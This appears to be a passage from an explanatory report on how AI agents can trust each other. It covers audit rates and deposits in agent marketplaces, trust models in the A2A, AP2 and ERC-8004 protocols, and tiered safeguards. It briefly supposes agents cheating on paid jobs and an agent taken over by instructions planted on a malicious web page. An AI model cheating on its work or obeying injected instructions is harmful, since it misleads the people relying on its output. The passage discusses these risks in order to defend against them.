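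A busy supplier has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the market can audit a smaller share of its jobs. If an audit has a 90% chance of catching cheating, and a supplier gains as much by cheating on a job as the full payment for it, auditing each supplier about once every three days is enough, with a twofold safety margin, whether it does 200 jobs a day or 20,000. Newcomers have no unpaid earnings to lose yet, so the market always audits their first job and requires a deposit of about 11% of one payment. A supplier that does 2,000 jobs a day would undergo about 21 audits before its unpaid earnings reached their normal level.

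The scheme fails if audits wrongly flag honest work too often. If honest suppliers will accept losing 1% of their income to mistakes, audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. If they wrongly flag 1%, no audit rate both deters cheating and keeps honest suppliers in the market. Holding payments for longer doesn't help, because the market can then audit fewer jobs but each mistake takes more money from an honest supplier.

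This approach suits work that someone can repeat and compare. A fault in a patch may not appear until months after the supplier is paid, and delaying payment much longer would drive away suppliers who need the money.

### What current protocols provide

Hu and Rong sort the ways agents can establish trust into six models. A *claim* is an agent's description of itself, while a *brief* is a credential, usually from a third party. *Proof* means cryptographic evidence of what an agent did. *Stake* is a deposit, *reputation* is feedback from others, and *constraint* means limits on what an agent can do. Claims, briefs and reputation mainly help an agent estimate another's reliability. Proof makes checks easier or better, stake makes cheating less profitable, and constraint reduces the loss.

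They apply these categories to three protocols, shared rules that let agents from different developers work together. Google's A2A lets agents find and message each other. AP2, from Google, PayPal and others, lets agents buy things for users. ERC-8004 is the blockchain registry whose ratings Xiong and colleagues studied.

| Model | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agent's description of its skills | List of approved participants | Agent's registration file |
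| Brief | Website certificates and access tokens | Signed record of what the user authorised | Optional credentials |
| Proof | Not specified | Signatures on that record | Repeated runs, hardware attestations or cryptographic proofs |
| Stake | Not specified | Not specified | Optional deposits behind those checks |
| Reputation | Not specified | Not specified | Customer ratings |
| Constraint | Access limits set by each operator | Agents don't handle card details directly | Limits in blockchain programs |

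None of these features shows by itself that an ordinary piece of work is good. An A2A agent can describe itself as an expert programmer without evidence. AP2's records can prove that a user authorised a purchase of up to $200, but not that the agent chose a sensible product. ERC-8004's specification covers the most models, but Xiong and colleagues found that its registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by 13 May 2026. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* leaves penalties to whoever runs those checks, and warns that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

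### Starting from no trust

Hu and Rong argue that agents should begin by trusting nothing, then add only the assumptions that a task needs. Their main reason is that a language model's behaviour can change suddenly. An agent with an excellent record may read a malicious web page and start following the page's instructions, so the record is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. They would also make agents earn trust again after a major update, because the new model may behave differently.

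The argument against constant checking is that it can use more resources than the work is worth. *Intelligent AI Delegation* counts negotiation, contracts and verification as part of the overhead of handing over a task, and proposes that agents skip these steps for short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results.

Hu and Rong propose four levels of safeguards. An agent that only reads public information or writes drafts can rely on other agents' descriptions of themselves. Small, reversible changes require signatures and perhaps a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences require proofs or agreement among several checkers, and life-critical ones also require human oversight.

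Matching safeguards to the harm an action could do works only if someone classifies each action correctly. A patch that changes one line of a program's logging code looks small and reversible, but if that line writes users' passwords to the log, undoing the patch won't make the passwords secret again. When an agent can't tell how much harm an output could do, it has good reason to start with the stricter safeguards.
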